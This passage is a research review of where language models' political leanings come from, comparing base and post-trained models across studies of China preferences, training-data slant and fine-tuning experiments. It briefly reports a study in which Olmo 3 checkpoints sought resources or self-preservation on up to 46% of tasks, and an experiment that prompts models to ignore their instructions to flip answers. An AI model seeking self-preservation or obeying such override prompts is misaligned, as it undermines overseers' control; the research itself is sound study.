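But some users do insist, and models differ widely in how they respond. Timoneda found that GPT-5.5 took a position on abortion in 93% of its replies, even though no multiple-choice format forced it to. When users had revealed nothing about themselves, the positions in its first replies averaged 6.8 out of 10, on the side of legal abortion. Gemma 4 31B refused all 900 times, even under pressure, so users who asked it directly would hardly ever see a lean found in its forced-choice answers.

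A model can decline every direct question about abortion and still agree with users elsewhere in the conversation. When strongly liberal users explained their views before asking the question, Gemma's replies to three of their four statements leaned towards their side, with averages from 6.0 to 7.0.

Forced answers can be informative even if they are only defaults. A model that picks the same side across many wordings and both orders of the options has a stable default. That default could matter whenever someone uses the model to choose between two things, such as picking the better of two essays about gun control. But it isn't a good estimate of what the model says when nobody asks it to choose.

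Contrary to Tam, Jeong and colleagues conclude that abstention conceals bias. Their post-trained models often chose "unknown" on one set of questions that offered it, but leaned towards stereotypes on another set that offered only two answers. This result fits both their conclusion and Tam's claim that the format creates the lean. The two sets contain different questions, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the format.

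A better test would ask the base model and its post-trained version the same questions twice, once with an option to take no side and once without it. If their forced answers match and only the post-trained model uses the no-side option, post-training mainly changed the model's willingness to take a side. If their forced answers also differ, post-training changed which side the model picks when it must choose one.

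## Is the political lean created in post-training or already in the base?

When an assistant leans to one side and its base model scores close to neutral, post-training may have created the lean. The base model may also have had the lean already without showing it, for example because it answered the questions badly. Researchers have found evidence for both explanations, usually on different questions and different models.

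### Neutral scores on political tests

In *The Political Preferences of LLMs*, Rozado (2024) gave 11 political orientation tests, including the Political Compass, to 24 chat models and to five base models from the GPT-3 and Llama 2 series. Most tests put the chat models left of centre. The base models scored near the centre, and their scores were hardly distinguishable from those produced by random answers.

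The base models also gave more invalid replies, 42% on average compared with 11% for the chat models. GPT-3.5 Turbo matched each reply to one of the test's answers. Rozado agreed with its match only 56% of the time in a sample of base-model replies (a kappa of 0.41), and 93% of the time for the chat models. He called the base results "suggestive but ultimately inconclusive".

That caution was justified, because random answers pull the measured lean towards the centre. Suppose only 40% of a base model's recorded answers reflect its real lean and the rest are random. A real lean of 30 points would then be measured as 12. If the chat model had the same lean but always answered coherently, the test would show an 18-point shift even though the lean hadn't changed.

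Rozado similarly suggested that the left lean could come from the pre-training data and emerge only after fine-tuning, even if the fine-tuning is politically neutral. His data couldn't confirm this or rule it out.

He did show that a fairly small amount of fine-tuning can give a model a political lean. He trained one copy of GPT-3.5 Turbo on about 34,000 pieces of left-leaning text and another on about 32,000 pieces of right-leaning text, and each moved in the intended direction. This doesn't tell us whether developers' own post-training did the same.

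*Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems* (Rozado, 2025) compared policy recommendations and comments on public figures written by base and chat models. It measured whether their wording was closer to that of Democrats or Republicans in Congress, whether GPT-4o mini classified the recommendations as left-leaning, and whether the comments were more positive about left-wing politicians. By all three measures, the base models leaned mildly left, less than the chat models did. Political orientation tests still placed the base models near the centre.

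This is good evidence that a neutral test score can hide a lean, but the evidence depends on where these measures put the centre. Rozado points out that phrases typical of Democrats, such as "health insurance", may be more common in everyday English than Republican ones such as "balanced budget". GPT-4o mini's standard for a centrist policy may also be off. Such errors would affect base and chat models alike, so the finding that chat models lean further is more reliable than the finding that base models lean at all.

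### Seven developers and China

The best evidence that post-training creates a lean comes from Bladon and Bent. They used 79 scenarios covering 13 kinds of dispute, from airspace incursions to trade coercion, filled them with 28 pairs of countries drawn from a set of eight, and asked the questions in English, French and Chinese. This table shows each model's preference for China, in log-odds, when asked in English about the 31 scenarios that passed their two-question filter. The base scores and shifts for LLaMA and Gemma are approximate, calculated from the final scores and the average shift.

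| Model | Developer's country | Base | Post-trained | Shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | China | -0.15 | +2.91 | +3.06 |
| GLM 4 9B | China | -1.47 | -0.10 | +1.36 |
| Baichuan 2 7B | China | -0.25 | +0.17 | +0.42 |
| Yi 1.5 9B | China | -0.47 | -0.72 | -0.25 |
| Mistral 7B | France | -0.73 | -2.77 | -2.04 |
| LLaMA 3 8B | United States | about -0.2 | -0.96 | about -0.75 |
| Gemma 4 8B | United States | about -0.25 | -1.01 | about -0.75 |

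Qwen's shift is the most striking. Its base model's score was not significantly different from neutral (p = 0.15), while its post-trained version favoured China by odds of about 18 to 1. Bladon and Bent describe this as an 18-fold shift in odds, but the base model's odds were about 0.86 to 1, so the odds rose about 21-fold.

Qwen also favoured China on every type of dispute, from export controls on technology (+0.54) to sovereignty (+4.95). The average was nearly the same for politically sensitive types (3.10) as for routine ones (3.09). The scenarios deliberately leave out Taiwan, Tiananmen and Xinjiang. If Alibaba trained the model only on how to handle such topics, the effect must have spread well beyond them.

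Six of the seven models moved towards their developer's side, which for Western developers means away from China. The count alone is weak evidence, because if each model were equally likely to move either way, a result at least this lopsided would occur one time in eight (p = 0.125). A t-test, which also accounts for the size of each shift, gives p = 0.032.

The t-test result depends heavily on two doubtful cases. Removing GLM 4, whose base model looks unlike the others, raises p to about 0.07. Also removing Mistral, whose base model gave almost no probability to the permitted answers, raises it to about 0.17. The claim that post-training moves models towards their developer's side is therefore plausible but unproven. The shift in Qwen, however, is too large to be chance.

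Yi is the one exception, but it moved only 0.25 away from China, and its final score wasn't quite significantly different from neutral (p = 0.06). That score is an average of mixed results. The post-trained Yi favoured China clearly over the United States (+1.43) and slightly over Japan (+0.28), but disfavoured it against the other five countries.

Mistral also fits the description "towards the developer's side" only loosely. The French company's assistant disfavoured France in English, with a score of -1.46, and favoured it only in French, at +0.45. Bladon and Bent interpret this as the developer's language bringing out a home preference. That may be right, but the total probability on the two answers was 0.09 in English and 0.60 in French, so the English score describes a small part of what the model would have written. French prompts also moved five of the other six models towards France,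 though by less than half as much.

Switching the prompts from English to Chinese didn't reliably move post-trained models towards China more than it moved their bases. Five of the seven post-trained models moved that way, but their bases did too, and the difference was well within what chance could produce (p = 0.66).

All seven base models moved towards China when the scenarios were in Chinese, by 0.06 to 0.81. This suggests they had picked up some associations between languages and countries before post-training. The shift could also come from the wording of the translations, since Claude translated the scenarios and every model read the same text.

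Bladon and Bent concede that they can't generally tell whether post-training adds a bias or makes their test sensitive to one the base model already had. Their title makes the stronger claim that the bias comes from "the Humans, Not the Data".

### A new lean or a stronger one?

Some of the shifts in the table could come from post-training strengthening an existing preference rather than creating a new one. If post-training magnifies country preferences by 2 to 20 times, as Yao and colleagues found for answers to factual questions, a base model that slightly disfavours China will become an assistant that clearly disfavours it.

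Four of the seven pairs fit this explanation. Mistral, LLaMA, Gemma and Yi all disfavoured China slightly as base models and more strongly after post-training. The preference became roughly four times as large in the three Western models and about one and a half times as large in Yi.

Amplification can't explain Qwen's shift, because it would have kept the base model's score of -0.15 negative, and the assistant scored +2.91. Even if the base's true score were about +0.04, the top of its margin of error, post-training would have had to multiply it by about 70. Baichuan's score also changed sign, but both of its scores are close to zero. GLM 4's preference shrank.

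If post-training didn't create Qwen's preference, the remaining possibility is that the base model already has it but doesn't express it when picking a letter. Bladon and Bent argue against this because the same test reveals a strong preference in the assistant. That shows the test can detect a preference in the assistant, but not that it can detect one in the base model. The base model's high answer mass is a better reason to believe its neutral score, but it isn't conclusive.

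*Tracing LLM Bias across Training* examined social stereotypes, not political lean, in small base and post-trained models from the OLMo 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.2 families. Post-training changed the strength of individual stereotypes but largely kept their relative order.

Vo, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *Deep and shallow biases in language models*, studied arbitrary choices, such as naming a random butterfly. They called a preference deep if a model kept giving the same answer when the question appeared in everyday scenarios, and shallow if the answer depended on the direct wording. The Olmo 3 7B base showed a deep preference on 9.8% of the 4,442 questions and a shallow one on 8.0%. The finished assistant showed a deep preference on 12.6% and a shallow one on 38.9%, so most of what post-training added depended on the wording.

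The deep preferences were also more likely to match the base. After supervised fine-tuning, the model's favourite answer matched the base's for 62.3% of the deepest preferences, but only 20.7% of the shallowest. A preference about butterflies isn't political, so this is only a parallel to political lean. Qwen's preference for China may well be a counterexample, since it survived three rewordings of the question and its base didn't appear to share it.

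### Political content in the training data

The case that the lean is already in the base model starts with the training data. In a study first posted in September 2025 and later extended to newer models, Ceron and colleagues took large random samples of the data used to train Olmo 3, Falcon 2 and Pythia, excluding collections of code and mathematics. Two language models, Qwen3.5-27B and Gemma 4 31B, labelled each document left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral. Gemma determined the label when one model labelled a document left-leaning and the other right-leaning.

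| Training data | Left-leaning | Right-leaning | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3, pre-training | 3.84% | 2.17% | 1.77 |
| Olmo 3, mid-training | 3.06% | 1.85% | 1.66 |
| Falcon 2, pre-training | 3.13% | 1.38% | 2.27 |
| Pythia, pre-training | 4.46% | 1.75% | 2.55 |
| Olmo 3, supervised fine-tuning | 2.27% | 0.36% | 6.28 |
| Olmo 3, preference optimisation | 1.88% | 0.42% | 4.46 |

Left-leaning documents outnumbered right-leaning ones everywhere. The real imbalance may be larger, because on news articles that people had rated, the two labeling models found 75% of the right-leaning articles but only 59% of the left-leaning ones.

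Ceron and colleagues also counted articles from news outlets with a known lean, classifying each article by its outlet rather than by the classifier's left and right labels. Between 80% and 86% of the matching articles came from left-leaning outlets. This is a weak check, because 74 of the 94 outlets on their list, or 79%, were left-leaning.

The table supports both sides of the dispute. The base models' training data already lean left, but the post-training data are much more lopsided, although they contain less political material. "Humans or data" is also a poor way to frame the question, since post-training uses data too.

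Ceron and colleagues compared the skew in the data with the skew in the model on eight policy issues, including migration, welfare, the environment and law and order, because the two can differ. To measure the skew in the data, they used GPT-5.4 mini to label each document as supporting or opposing a policy. For each issue, they then subtracted the number of opposing documents from the number of supporting ones and divided by the total of both, so scores range from -1 to 1.

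One study tested models on 239 statements from voting-advice questionnaires in seven European countries. It put each statement in 72 forms, including negated and reversed versions, and sampled 30 answers to each. The Olmo 3 base model took the same sides as its post-trained versions, but less strongly, and it had no statistically significant stance on two of the eight issues.

Across the eight issues, the Olmo 3 base model's stances correlated at 0.92 with its pre-training data and 0.91 with its mid-training data. After supervised fine-tuning, the model's stances correlated at 0.96 with the fine-tuning data. For the Falcon 2 base model, which shares no data with Olmo 3, the correlation was 0.88.

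These correlations are strong evidence about the direction of the models' stances, but they don't measure the size of those stances. In a hypothetical example, a base model scores 0.05, 0.10, -0.05 and -0.10 on four issues, and its assistant scores 0.40, 0.80, -0.40 and -0.80. Both have the same correlation with the training data, even though post-training made every stance eight times as strong. A correlation that rises only from 0.91 to 0.96 is therefore compatible with a very large shift.

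With only eight issues, the estimates are also imprecise. The 95% interval for the correlation between the Olmo 3 base and its pre-training data runs from 0.62 to 0.99. Because the pre-training collections agree closely with one another (an average correlation of 0.96), the Olmo 3 base would probably match Pythia's data almost as well as its own. The result therefore points to a pattern common to large collections of English text rather than the effect of any particular collection.

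Another weakness of the Olmo 3 base as evidence is that its mid-training data already included fine-tuning conversations. Pythia would be a cleaner test because its data predate ChatGPT, but its base gave many invalid answers. Its correlation was 0.66, with an interval from -0.09 to 0.93, so the result is weak evidence either way.

### Supreme Court cases

In *Better Aligned with Survey Respondents or Training Data?*, Xu, Santosh and colleagues (2025) made a similar comparison on 32 US Supreme Court cases about issues such as abortion, voting rights and gun control. They asked eight models whether they agreed with each decision, sampling 30 answers per case. To measure how the pre-training data leaned, they searched it for documents with keywords from each case, such as "lethal injection", and had Llama 3 70B rate each document's support for the decision from 1 to 5.

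Xu and colleagues found that the political leanings of two post-trained OLMo models had correlations of 0.63 and 0.57 with those in Dolma, their base model's training data. Both models correlated significantly more strongly with Dolma than with the surveyed public, Democrats or Republicans. Llama 3 70B had a correlation of 0.53 with a public approximation of its training data and 0.48 with Democrats, a difference too small to be conclusive.

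But every model in the study was post-trained, so the results can't show how the base models would have answered. A correlation of 0.63 also leaves about 60% of the variation between cases unexplained, so post-training could still have a substantial effect.

Xu and colleagues also looked for a link with OLMo's post-training data and found no significant one. That is weak evidence that post-training had no effect, because the fine-tuning data had relevant documents for only 15 of the 32 cases and the preference data for only 10. Post-training can also change a model's answers on abortion even if none of the training data is about abortion.

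### Changing the pre-training data

Unlike correlations, an experiment can show that the data caused the lean. In *State media control influences large language models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) continued pre-training Llama 2 13B on one of three sets of Chinese documents: news scripted by the Chinese government, other state-controlled news on similar topics, or ordinary Chinese web text. Each version then went through standard post-training in English. The researchers compared each version's answers to 144 questions about China with those of a version without the extra pre-training.

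After extra pre-training on only 6,400 scripted news articles, the model's answers to questions in Chinese were more favourable to the Chinese government than the original model's almost 80% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference. The other two sets of documents had smaller effects in the same direction. When asked whether China is an autocracy, the original model answered that it is, while the version trained on the most scripted news answered that China is a democratic country.

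This shows that a lean from pre-training can survive ordinary post-training. It doesn't show how much of any real model's lean arose this way, because the extra articles came at the end of pre-training, where they may have more influence than the same articles scattered among trillions of tokens. Rozado's fine-tuned models show that post-training can also produce a lean, so showing that one phase could have produced a model's lean doesn't establish that it did.

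The effect was strongest in Chinese and weaker in English, so comparing the two languages can test the inheritance explanation for Qwen. If Qwen had absorbed a preference for China from Chinese state media, the preference should be clearest in Chinese. But in Bladon and Bent's test, the Qwen base was almost exactly neutral in Chinese, at about -0.02, and the assistant favoured China less in Chinese (+1.92) than in English (+2.91).

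Bladon and Bent explain that drop by saying the assistant's preference was already saturated in English. This isn't convincing, because log-odds have no upper limit and the same model reached +4.95 on sovereignty disputes. The language pattern is only modest evidence that Qwen's preference came from post-training, since praising a government is different from taking its side in a dispute with Japan.

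The causes are even harder to separate for models without a public base model. *Large language models reflect the ideology of their creators* notes that a developer's region affects its choice of training data, the languages it supports and its moderation policies. A pro-China answer from a Chinese chatbot could come from any of these.

### Do the findings conflict?

One study found that base models are neutral and another found that they already take sides, but these findings don't necessarily conflict, because no two of the studies tested the same thing.

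| Study | Questions | Models | Result for base models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rozado's 2024 study | Political orientation tests | GPT-3 and Llama 2 | Near the centre, close to random |
| Rozado's 2025 study | Free text about US politics | Several base models | Mild left lean |
| Bladon and Bent | Disputes between countries | Seven pairs of 7B to 9B | Six close to neutral on China |
| Ceron and colleagues | European policy statements | Olmo 3, Falcon 2, Pythia | Olmo 3 takes the same sides as its assistant, less strongly |
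| Xu and colleagues | US Supreme Court cases | Eight post-trained models | Not tested |

A base model could easily lean toward a larger welfare state without leaning toward either China or Japan. The internet contains many arguments about welfare, and a model could absorb their overall slant, but few documents discuss an invented incident in which one unnamed country shoots down another's plane.

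The measures differ as well. Bladon and Bent report how strong a preference is, while Ceron and colleagues report whether a model's pattern of stances across issues matches the pattern in its training data. A base model with weak but consistent stances would look neutral in the first study and strongly aligned with its data in the second. An easy check would be to correlate each base model's preferences across the eight countries with its assistant's.

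On present evidence, the answer depends on the topic. On left-right policy questions, the direction of the lean probably comes at least partly from the base model, and post-training strengthens it. On China, post-training most likely created Qwen's preference. For the Western models, the data are about equally consistent with post-training having created a preference on China and with it having strengthened an existing one.

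### Separating the explanations

To separate amplification from a new lean, researchers need results for individual questions. Let x be the base model's lean on a question and y the post-trained model's, both positive towards the left. A straight line through the results for many questions has the form:

y = a·x + b

A slope (a) above 1 means post-training amplified leans the base already had. An intercept (b) above 0 means post-training added a push to the left on every question, including those where the base was neutral. If post-training did neither, a would be 1 and b would be 0.

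Noise in the base model's answers distorts both numbers. If only a share R of the variation in x is real and the rest is noise, the fitted line will on average have:

slope = a·R

intercept = b + a·(1 − R)·(average x)

Suppose post-training tripled every lean and added no new lean, so a is 3 and b is 0. If R is 0.4 and the base's average lean is 0.1, the fitted slope will be only 1.2 and the intercept 0.18. The fit misses most of the amplification and wrongly suggests that post-training added a new lean. Since base models usually answer less consistently than assistants, an uncorrected analysis will tend to overstate how much of the lean post-training created. The correlation between the base's answers to two different wordings of each question gives a rough estimate of R.

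This calculation can't find a lean that the base never expresses. To look for one, a researcher could test Rozado's suggestion directly by fine-tuning a base model on instructions with no political content, such as cooking and arithmetic, and then asking it contested questions. If a lean appeared, it would be hard to attribute to political content in the fine-tuning data. The researcher would still need to repeat the training with several sets of neutral instructions, because Kamal and colleagues found that even politically neutral fine-tuning usually changed a model's Political Compass scores. If the base had a hidden lean, all the sets should bring out the same one.

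## Which stage of post-training moves the answers?

Comparing a base model with its finished assistant shows only the net shift from post-training. Suppose 40% of a base model's answers support a policy. Support rises to 65% after supervised fine-tuning (SFT), falls to 45% after preference optimisation and ends at 50% after reinforcement learning. Someone who tested only the first and last models would see a 10-point rise, but not that fine-tuning had raised support by 25 points and preference optimisation had then lowered it by 20.

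Comparing saved models from each stage would show which stage moved the answers. The signed changes from the stages add up to the total change, but the distances might not. For example, if three stages change the probability of answering "yes" to a yes-or-no question by +25, −20 and +5 percentage points, the total change is +10 points. The total variation distances for the three stages are 0.25, 0.20 and 0.05, which add up to 0.50, five times the distance between the first and last models. It therefore makes little sense to say that one stage caused 70% of a distance unless every stage moved the answers in the same direction.

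### Following a model through its checkpoints

A real model can change direction during post-training. *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (2026) tested saved versions of Olmo 3 on 76 tasks for instrumental convergence, the tendency to seek things such as resources or self-preservation because they help with almost any goal. The model showed this behaviour on 25% of the tasks after SFT, 38% after direct preference optimisation (DPO) and 46% at step 200 of reinforcement learning, but only about 12% at the end. The net changes also understate how many tasks changed. Between SFT and DPO, the behaviour appeared on 18 tasks and disappeared on 8, for a net rise of 10.

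Different traits can change at different stages. In *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026), OLMo 2 7B's failures on a recall test fell from 194 to 58 out of 400 after SFT and hardly changed afterwards. But *Measuring the Assistant's Harmlessness Preferences on the User Turn* (2026) found that Olmo 3.1 32B Instruct's preference for harmless options stayed flat through SFT and jumped at DPO.

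Checkpoints show when a trait changed, but not why, because developers usually change the training method and the data at the same time. The Think version of Olmo 3 32B went through the same stages as Instruct, including DPO, but never acquired the preference for harmless options. The preference pairs for Instruct compared chat replies, while those for Think compared a strong model's reasoning with a weak model's. So DPO can't be the whole cause, and the most likely explanation is the content of the preference pairs.

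The order of the stages matters too. In reinforcement learning, a model learns from its own outputs, so an earlier stage changes what the later one learns from. *Understanding the Synergy between SFT, RLVR, and OPD in LLM Post-Training* (2026) compared checkpoints that had reached the same accuracy by different training methods, and found that they responded very differently to the same reinforcement learning. A change measured at one stage therefore depends on the model that entered that stage, and might not recur in another recipe.

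Checkpoint labels also need checking. According to *Tracing LLM Bias across Training*, the main download of the OLMo 2 13B base matches both a checkpoint labelled as pre-training and one labelled as mid-training. A researcher comparing these two checkpoints would find no change and might conclude that mid-training had no effect.

To find causes, researchers have to do the post-training themselves and change one thing at a time. Two studies have done this with contested questions.

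### Fine-tuning the same bases on different data

Bhatia and colleagues fine-tuned each of four base models, Llama 3 (3B and 8B parameters) and Qwen 3 (4B and 8B), on either WildChat or Alpaca. The WildChat data consisted of about 256,000 examples from real conversations between people and chatbots. The Alpaca data consisted of about 47,000 examples of instructions and replies, which an OpenAI model had written by imitating 175 human-written ones.

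They ran their 550 prompts on every saved checkpoint and used GPT-4o to classify the stance of each reply. As a check, they also had Gemini 2.5 Pro classify 25,000 of the replies, and its labels matched GPT-4o's on 93% of them.

The study uses two measures for each stance:

drift magnitude = probability of the stance at the end − probability at the start

drift time = training steps until the stance is close to its peak or low point / total training steps

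"Close" means within the 95% confidence interval of the highest or lowest probability the stance reaches during training.

Training Llama 3B on WildChat raised its share of neutral answers on immigration by 38 percentage points, with a drift time of 0.09. Training the same base model on Alpaca raised neutral answers by 1 point and support by 15, so opposition must have fallen by about 16 points. The total variation distance was therefore about 0.16 for Alpaca and at least 0.38 for WildChat.

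The change with WildChat may have been even faster than its drift time of 0.09 suggests. Training took about 6,000 steps and Bhatia and colleagues saved a checkpoint every 500, so 0.09 corresponds to roughly the first checkpoint they could have tested.

Both results resemble the training data. Among the examples related to the test prompts, 72% of WildChat's were neutral, while 67% of Alpaca's supported the position in question. Bhatia and colleagues examined 500 of the neutral WildChat examples and found that 62% were refusals and 38% were balanced answers. They attribute the refusals to GPT-3.5, the chatbot used in the conversations. Much of what Llama learned about immigration from WildChat was therefore probably to decline to answer, as GPT-3.5 had.

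WildChat is also more than five times as large as Alpaca, so the different stances in the data may not fully explain the difference in magnitude. The true change may be larger than 0.38, because the "neutral" label can cover both a base model's wandering replies and an assistant's refusals.

### Preference optimisation with ordinary data

Bhatia and colleagues then trained the fine-tuned models further on two popular sets of preference pairs, UltraFeedback and HH-RLHF, each with about 61,000 pairs. They compared proximal policy optimisation (PPO), DPO and simple preference optimisation (SimPO). SimPO resembles DPO but doesn't compare the model with its starting point, and it mostly stops changing the model once the preferred reply is ahead by a set margin.

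This table converts their UltraFeedback results to total variation distance. Rounding in the original figures makes the last digit uncertain.

| Topic | PPO | DPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abortion | 0.06 | 0.13 | 0.11 |
| Immigration | 0.11 | 0.12 | 0.18 |
| Climate change | 0.20 | 0.11 | 0.27 |

Bhatia and colleagues describe these shifts as minimal to none. This is fair for PPO on abortion, since each topic has only 250 replies per model and sampling noise alone could produce a distance of up to about 0.05. But it understates the shift for SimPO on climate change, where support rose by 27 points.

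Neutral answers also became less common in all nine cases. Fine-tuning on WildChat had made Llama 3B more neutral on immigration, and DPO reversed about a third of that increase. Comparing only the base and final models would show the net increase but not the reversal.

They also read the low drift times at this stage as a sign that any change happened early, but that doesn't follow when the change is small. If a stance moves by less than the margin of error, it is already "close" to its peak when training starts, so its drift time will be low whether or not the change came early.

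### Why ordinary preference pairs move stances so little

Bhatia and colleagues attribute the small shifts to a small value gap, meaning that the preferred and rejected replies in most pairs take nearly the same stance. The replies differ mostly in length, tone and style.

It is easy to see why this matters for DPO. Its training signal depends on this margin:

margin = β × [change in log P(preferred reply) − change in log P(rejected reply)]

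Each change is measured from the model's starting point, and β is a constant. If every reply has exactly one stance, its log-probability splits into two parts:

log P(reply) = log P(stance) + log P(wording, given the stance)

When both replies take the same stance, the stance parts cancel and the margin depends only on the wording, so DPO does not directly make that stance more or less likely. Stances can still shift as a side effect, for example if the model learns to write longer replies and these tend to include more points of view.

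PPO could also shift a model's opinions if its reward model scores some opinions higher than others. Elle put Pew questions to seven open reward models and compared their scores with the answers of 60 demographic groups. Ranking the groups by how closely they matched each model gave similar orders, with an average correlation of 0.67. The models came closest to people in the American South with less formal education. As with base models, some of this could be because the scores differ little between answers.

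### Preference pairs with opposing stances

To test their explanation, Bhatia and colleagues built a dataset with a large value gap. They took 9,453 prompts from the two preference sets and had a Qwen 2.5 model write one reply in favour of a position and one against it. They made two versions of the data, one where the reply in favour was always preferred and one where it was always rejected.

The table shows the total variation distance for the Llama 3B model that had trained on WildChat, averaged over the 11 topics.

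| Method | Replies in favour preferred | Replies against preferred |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 0.02 | 0.07 |
| DPO | 0.43 | 0.53 |
| SimPO | 0.19 | 0.06 |

DPO produced large shifts. When the training data preferred replies against abortion, opposition to it rose by 90 points. On immigration, support rose by 53 points in one version and opposition rose by 46 in the other, whereas ordinary preference data had produced a distance of only 0.12.

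The other two methods, PPO and SimPO, fit the explanation less well. On climate change, PPO moved the model by 0.20 with ordinary data and by 0.05 with either version of the opinionated data. SimPO moved it by 0.27 with ordinary data and by 0.24 with the opinionated data in which the preferred replies were in favour. One likely reason is that the opinionated dataset is much smaller, so those runs had about a sixth as many training steps.

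Bhatia and colleagues attribute the differences between methods to how the methods work. For PPO, they confirmed that a weaker penalty on distance from the starting model allowed larger shifts. But they used a learning rate for DPO that was 20 times as high as for PPO and SimPO. The learning rate controls how far each training step changes the model, so it could account for much of DPO's larger shifts.

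They also conclude that DPO strengthens a stance the model already takes more easily than it installs the opposite one. Qwen 4B fits this, with average distances of 0.45 when the preferred replies were in favour and 0.31 when they were against. Llama 3B shows the reverse, although its support had less room to rise on some topics.

### Eleven mixtures of opinions

Liu and colleagues controlled the opinions in the training data more precisely. They used their filtered Pew questions, on which two groups' majorities disagree, to compare Democrats with Republicans, college graduates with people with no more than a high school education, and evangelical Protestants with everyone else. They set aside half the questions for testing, wrote 25 rewordings of each remaining question, and paired each rewording with one group's majority answer. They made 11 versions of the data, raising one group's share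 of the answers from 0% to 100% in steps of 10 points.

They trained the base versions of Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 3 8B and OLMo 2 7B on this data along five paths. All five began with SFT, because the base models' choices of option numbers could not be used as opinions. One path ended there, and the others continued with DPO, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), or both in either order. GRPO is a form of reinforcement learning that samples several answers to the same question, eight in this case, and makes the ones with above-average rewards more likely. They rewarded answers that matched the chosen group. The final stage of each path used the uneven mixture, and any earlier stages used an even one.

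The agreement score is the share of a model's answers that match group 1, among those that match either group's majority answer:

agreement = matches with group 1 / (matches with group 1 + matches with group 2)

With p for group 1's share of the training data, the amplification score shows whether the model is more lopsided than the data:

amplification = agreement − p, if p is above 0.5

amplification = p − agreement, if p is below 0.5

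For example, after SFT on data with 60% Democratic answers, Llama's agreement with Democrats was 0.72, so the amplification score was 0.12.

This table averages the amplification scores over the three models and three pairs of groups, leaving out the mixtures with 0%, 50% and 100%. The highest possible average is 25 points. Confidence is 0 if a model spreads its probability evenly over the options and 1 if it puts all of it on one.

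| Training path | Amplification, trained questions | Amplification, new questions | Confidence after an even mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 15.4 | −5.0 | Below 0.25 |
| SFT, then DPO | 16.5 | −6.6 | About 0.7 |
| SFT, then GRPO | 8.9 | −7.7 | About 0.5 |
| SFT, then DPO, then GRPO | 4.4 | −10.3 | Above 0.9 |
| SFT, then GRPO, then DPO | 12.9 | −8.8 | Nearly 0.8 |

SFT alone and the two paths that ended in DPO amplified the imbalance most. Where scores on new questions were negative, the models' answers still moved in the direction of the training data, but less far than the mixture itself.

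Liu and colleagues suggest that GRPO amplified least after DPO because DPO had made the model very confident. If all eight sampled answers are the same, they earn the same reward, so none is above average and GRPO has no training signal.

### Is the amplification real?

The score itself produces some of the amplification. Suppose 15 of a question's 25 rewordings come with the Democratic answer. A model that learns this perfectly will give that answer a probability of 60%. But the agreement score counts only the most probable answer, so if every question has the same mixture, the model's agreement with Democrats will be 1.0. Its amplification will be 40 points, even though its probabilities match the data exactly.

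Liu and colleagues checked this by repeating the analysis with full answer distributions. Amplification shrank on all five paths, with the largest drop after SFT alone, but it didn't disappear. This check has a similar problem because it compares the models with the groups' real survey answers, which often overlap heavily. If 60% of Democrats and 45% of Republicans say yes to a question, a model that perfectly learned a 60 to 40 mixture would match the Democrats exactly and get the highest possible Democratic score. A better check would compare the probability of the Democratic answer directly with its share of the training data.

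The confidence figures are better evidence that DPO sharpens a model's answers. A model that had accurately learned an even mixture of Democratic and Republican data would be unsure on every question. The models trained with DPO were mostly quite sure of their answers. They looked balanced overall only because they sided with Democrats on about half the questions and with Republicans on the rest.

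In another version of the experiment, the models wrote their reasoning before choosing an answer. For SFT and DPO, GPT-5.4 wrote the example reasoning after seeing the answer it had to support. In this version, agreement followed the mixture closely, with little or no amplification, and the learned preferences had less effect on new questions. The models were almost certain of their answer by the time they gave it, so they probably chose a side while writing the reasoning.

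A more serious doubt is whether the models had learned opinions at all. When Liu and colleagues reversed the order of the answer options at test time, the effect of the training data usually reversed too, so that more Democratic answers in training led to less agreement with Democrats. This suggests that the models had largely learned which option number to pick, not which opinion to hold. Bhatia and colleagues' DPO experiment avoids this problem because it used free-text replies, so it is the better evidence that opinionated training data can change a model's stance.

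### Undoing a preference

Liu and colleagues also tested how easily later training can remove a preference. They used SFT to make 11 versions of Llama 3.1 8B, whose agreement with Democrats ranged from 0.00 to 0.99, and trained each one further on all 11 mixtures.

A second round of SFT brought every version to an agreement of 0.5, using Democratic shares between 40% and 60%. DPO preserved more of the starting preference. An even mixture left the models close to where they had been, and undoing a strong preference required a clear majority of opposing answers.

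The paths with both DPO and GRPO were the least reliable. When GRPO came last, 4 of the 11 Llama versions, 5 of the Qwen versions and 8 of the OLMo versions did not reach equal agreement under any mixture. When DPO came last, the numbers were 3 for Llama, 7 for Qwen and 0 for OLMo. The order matters, but no single order was best for all three models.

SFT's advantage may again be largely due to its learning rate, which was 40 times as high as the rate for DPO and GRPO. Later stages commonly use lower rates, so the result is still relevant to standard recipes. But it doesn't show that SFT would be better at removing preferences if all the methods could change the model equally fast.

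Two models can also give similar final answers but differ in how easily a prompt changes those answers, which a survey of the final answers would not show. Liu and colleagues took Llama models that leaned Democratic after two stages and prompted them to ignore their instructions and choose the Republican answer. On average, 39% of the Democratic answers flipped if the model had been neutral after its first stage, 14% if it had leaned Democratic, and 2% if it had leaned Republican.

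A post-training stage can pass on a leaning even when its data contains no opinions. Liu and colleagues trained small student models to imitate the answers of teachers with opposite leanings, using only questions on mathematics, general knowledge or common sense. On the questions that the teachers had trained on, the teachers' agreement scores differed by 63 points on average, and their students' scores differed by 1.5 to 5.6 points. The effect is small, but it matters for recipes that end with distillation.

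### Fitting the results together

Bhatia and colleagues found that preference optimisation usually changed stances little, while Liu and colleagues found that it could produce strong preferences. Their results differ mostly because they used different data. Ordinary preference pairs rarely set one stance against another, but every pair that Liu and colleagues used for DPO did. When they balanced those pairs between the two groups, DPO left a model's existing preference mostly in place, much as ordinary data did for Bhatia and colleagues. The Olmo 3 models fit this pattern, since only the version whose preference data ranked chat replies became more inclined towards harmless options.

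The claim that SFT sets a model's values reasonably describes training on popular public datasets, but it isn't true of the methods in general. A developer could reverse a model's stance on an issue at the preference stage by supplying pairs whose responses differ on that issue.

The two studies also got different results from reinforcement learning. PPO barely moved the models even with opinionated data, while GRPO gave them clear preferences. But Liu and colleagues, who used GRPO, set a learning rate ten times as high, rewarded the chosen group's answer directly and had no penalty for moving away from the starting point. Developers often focus reinforcement learning on mathematics and code, so we can't learn much from either experiment about how that stage affects a typical assistant's politics.

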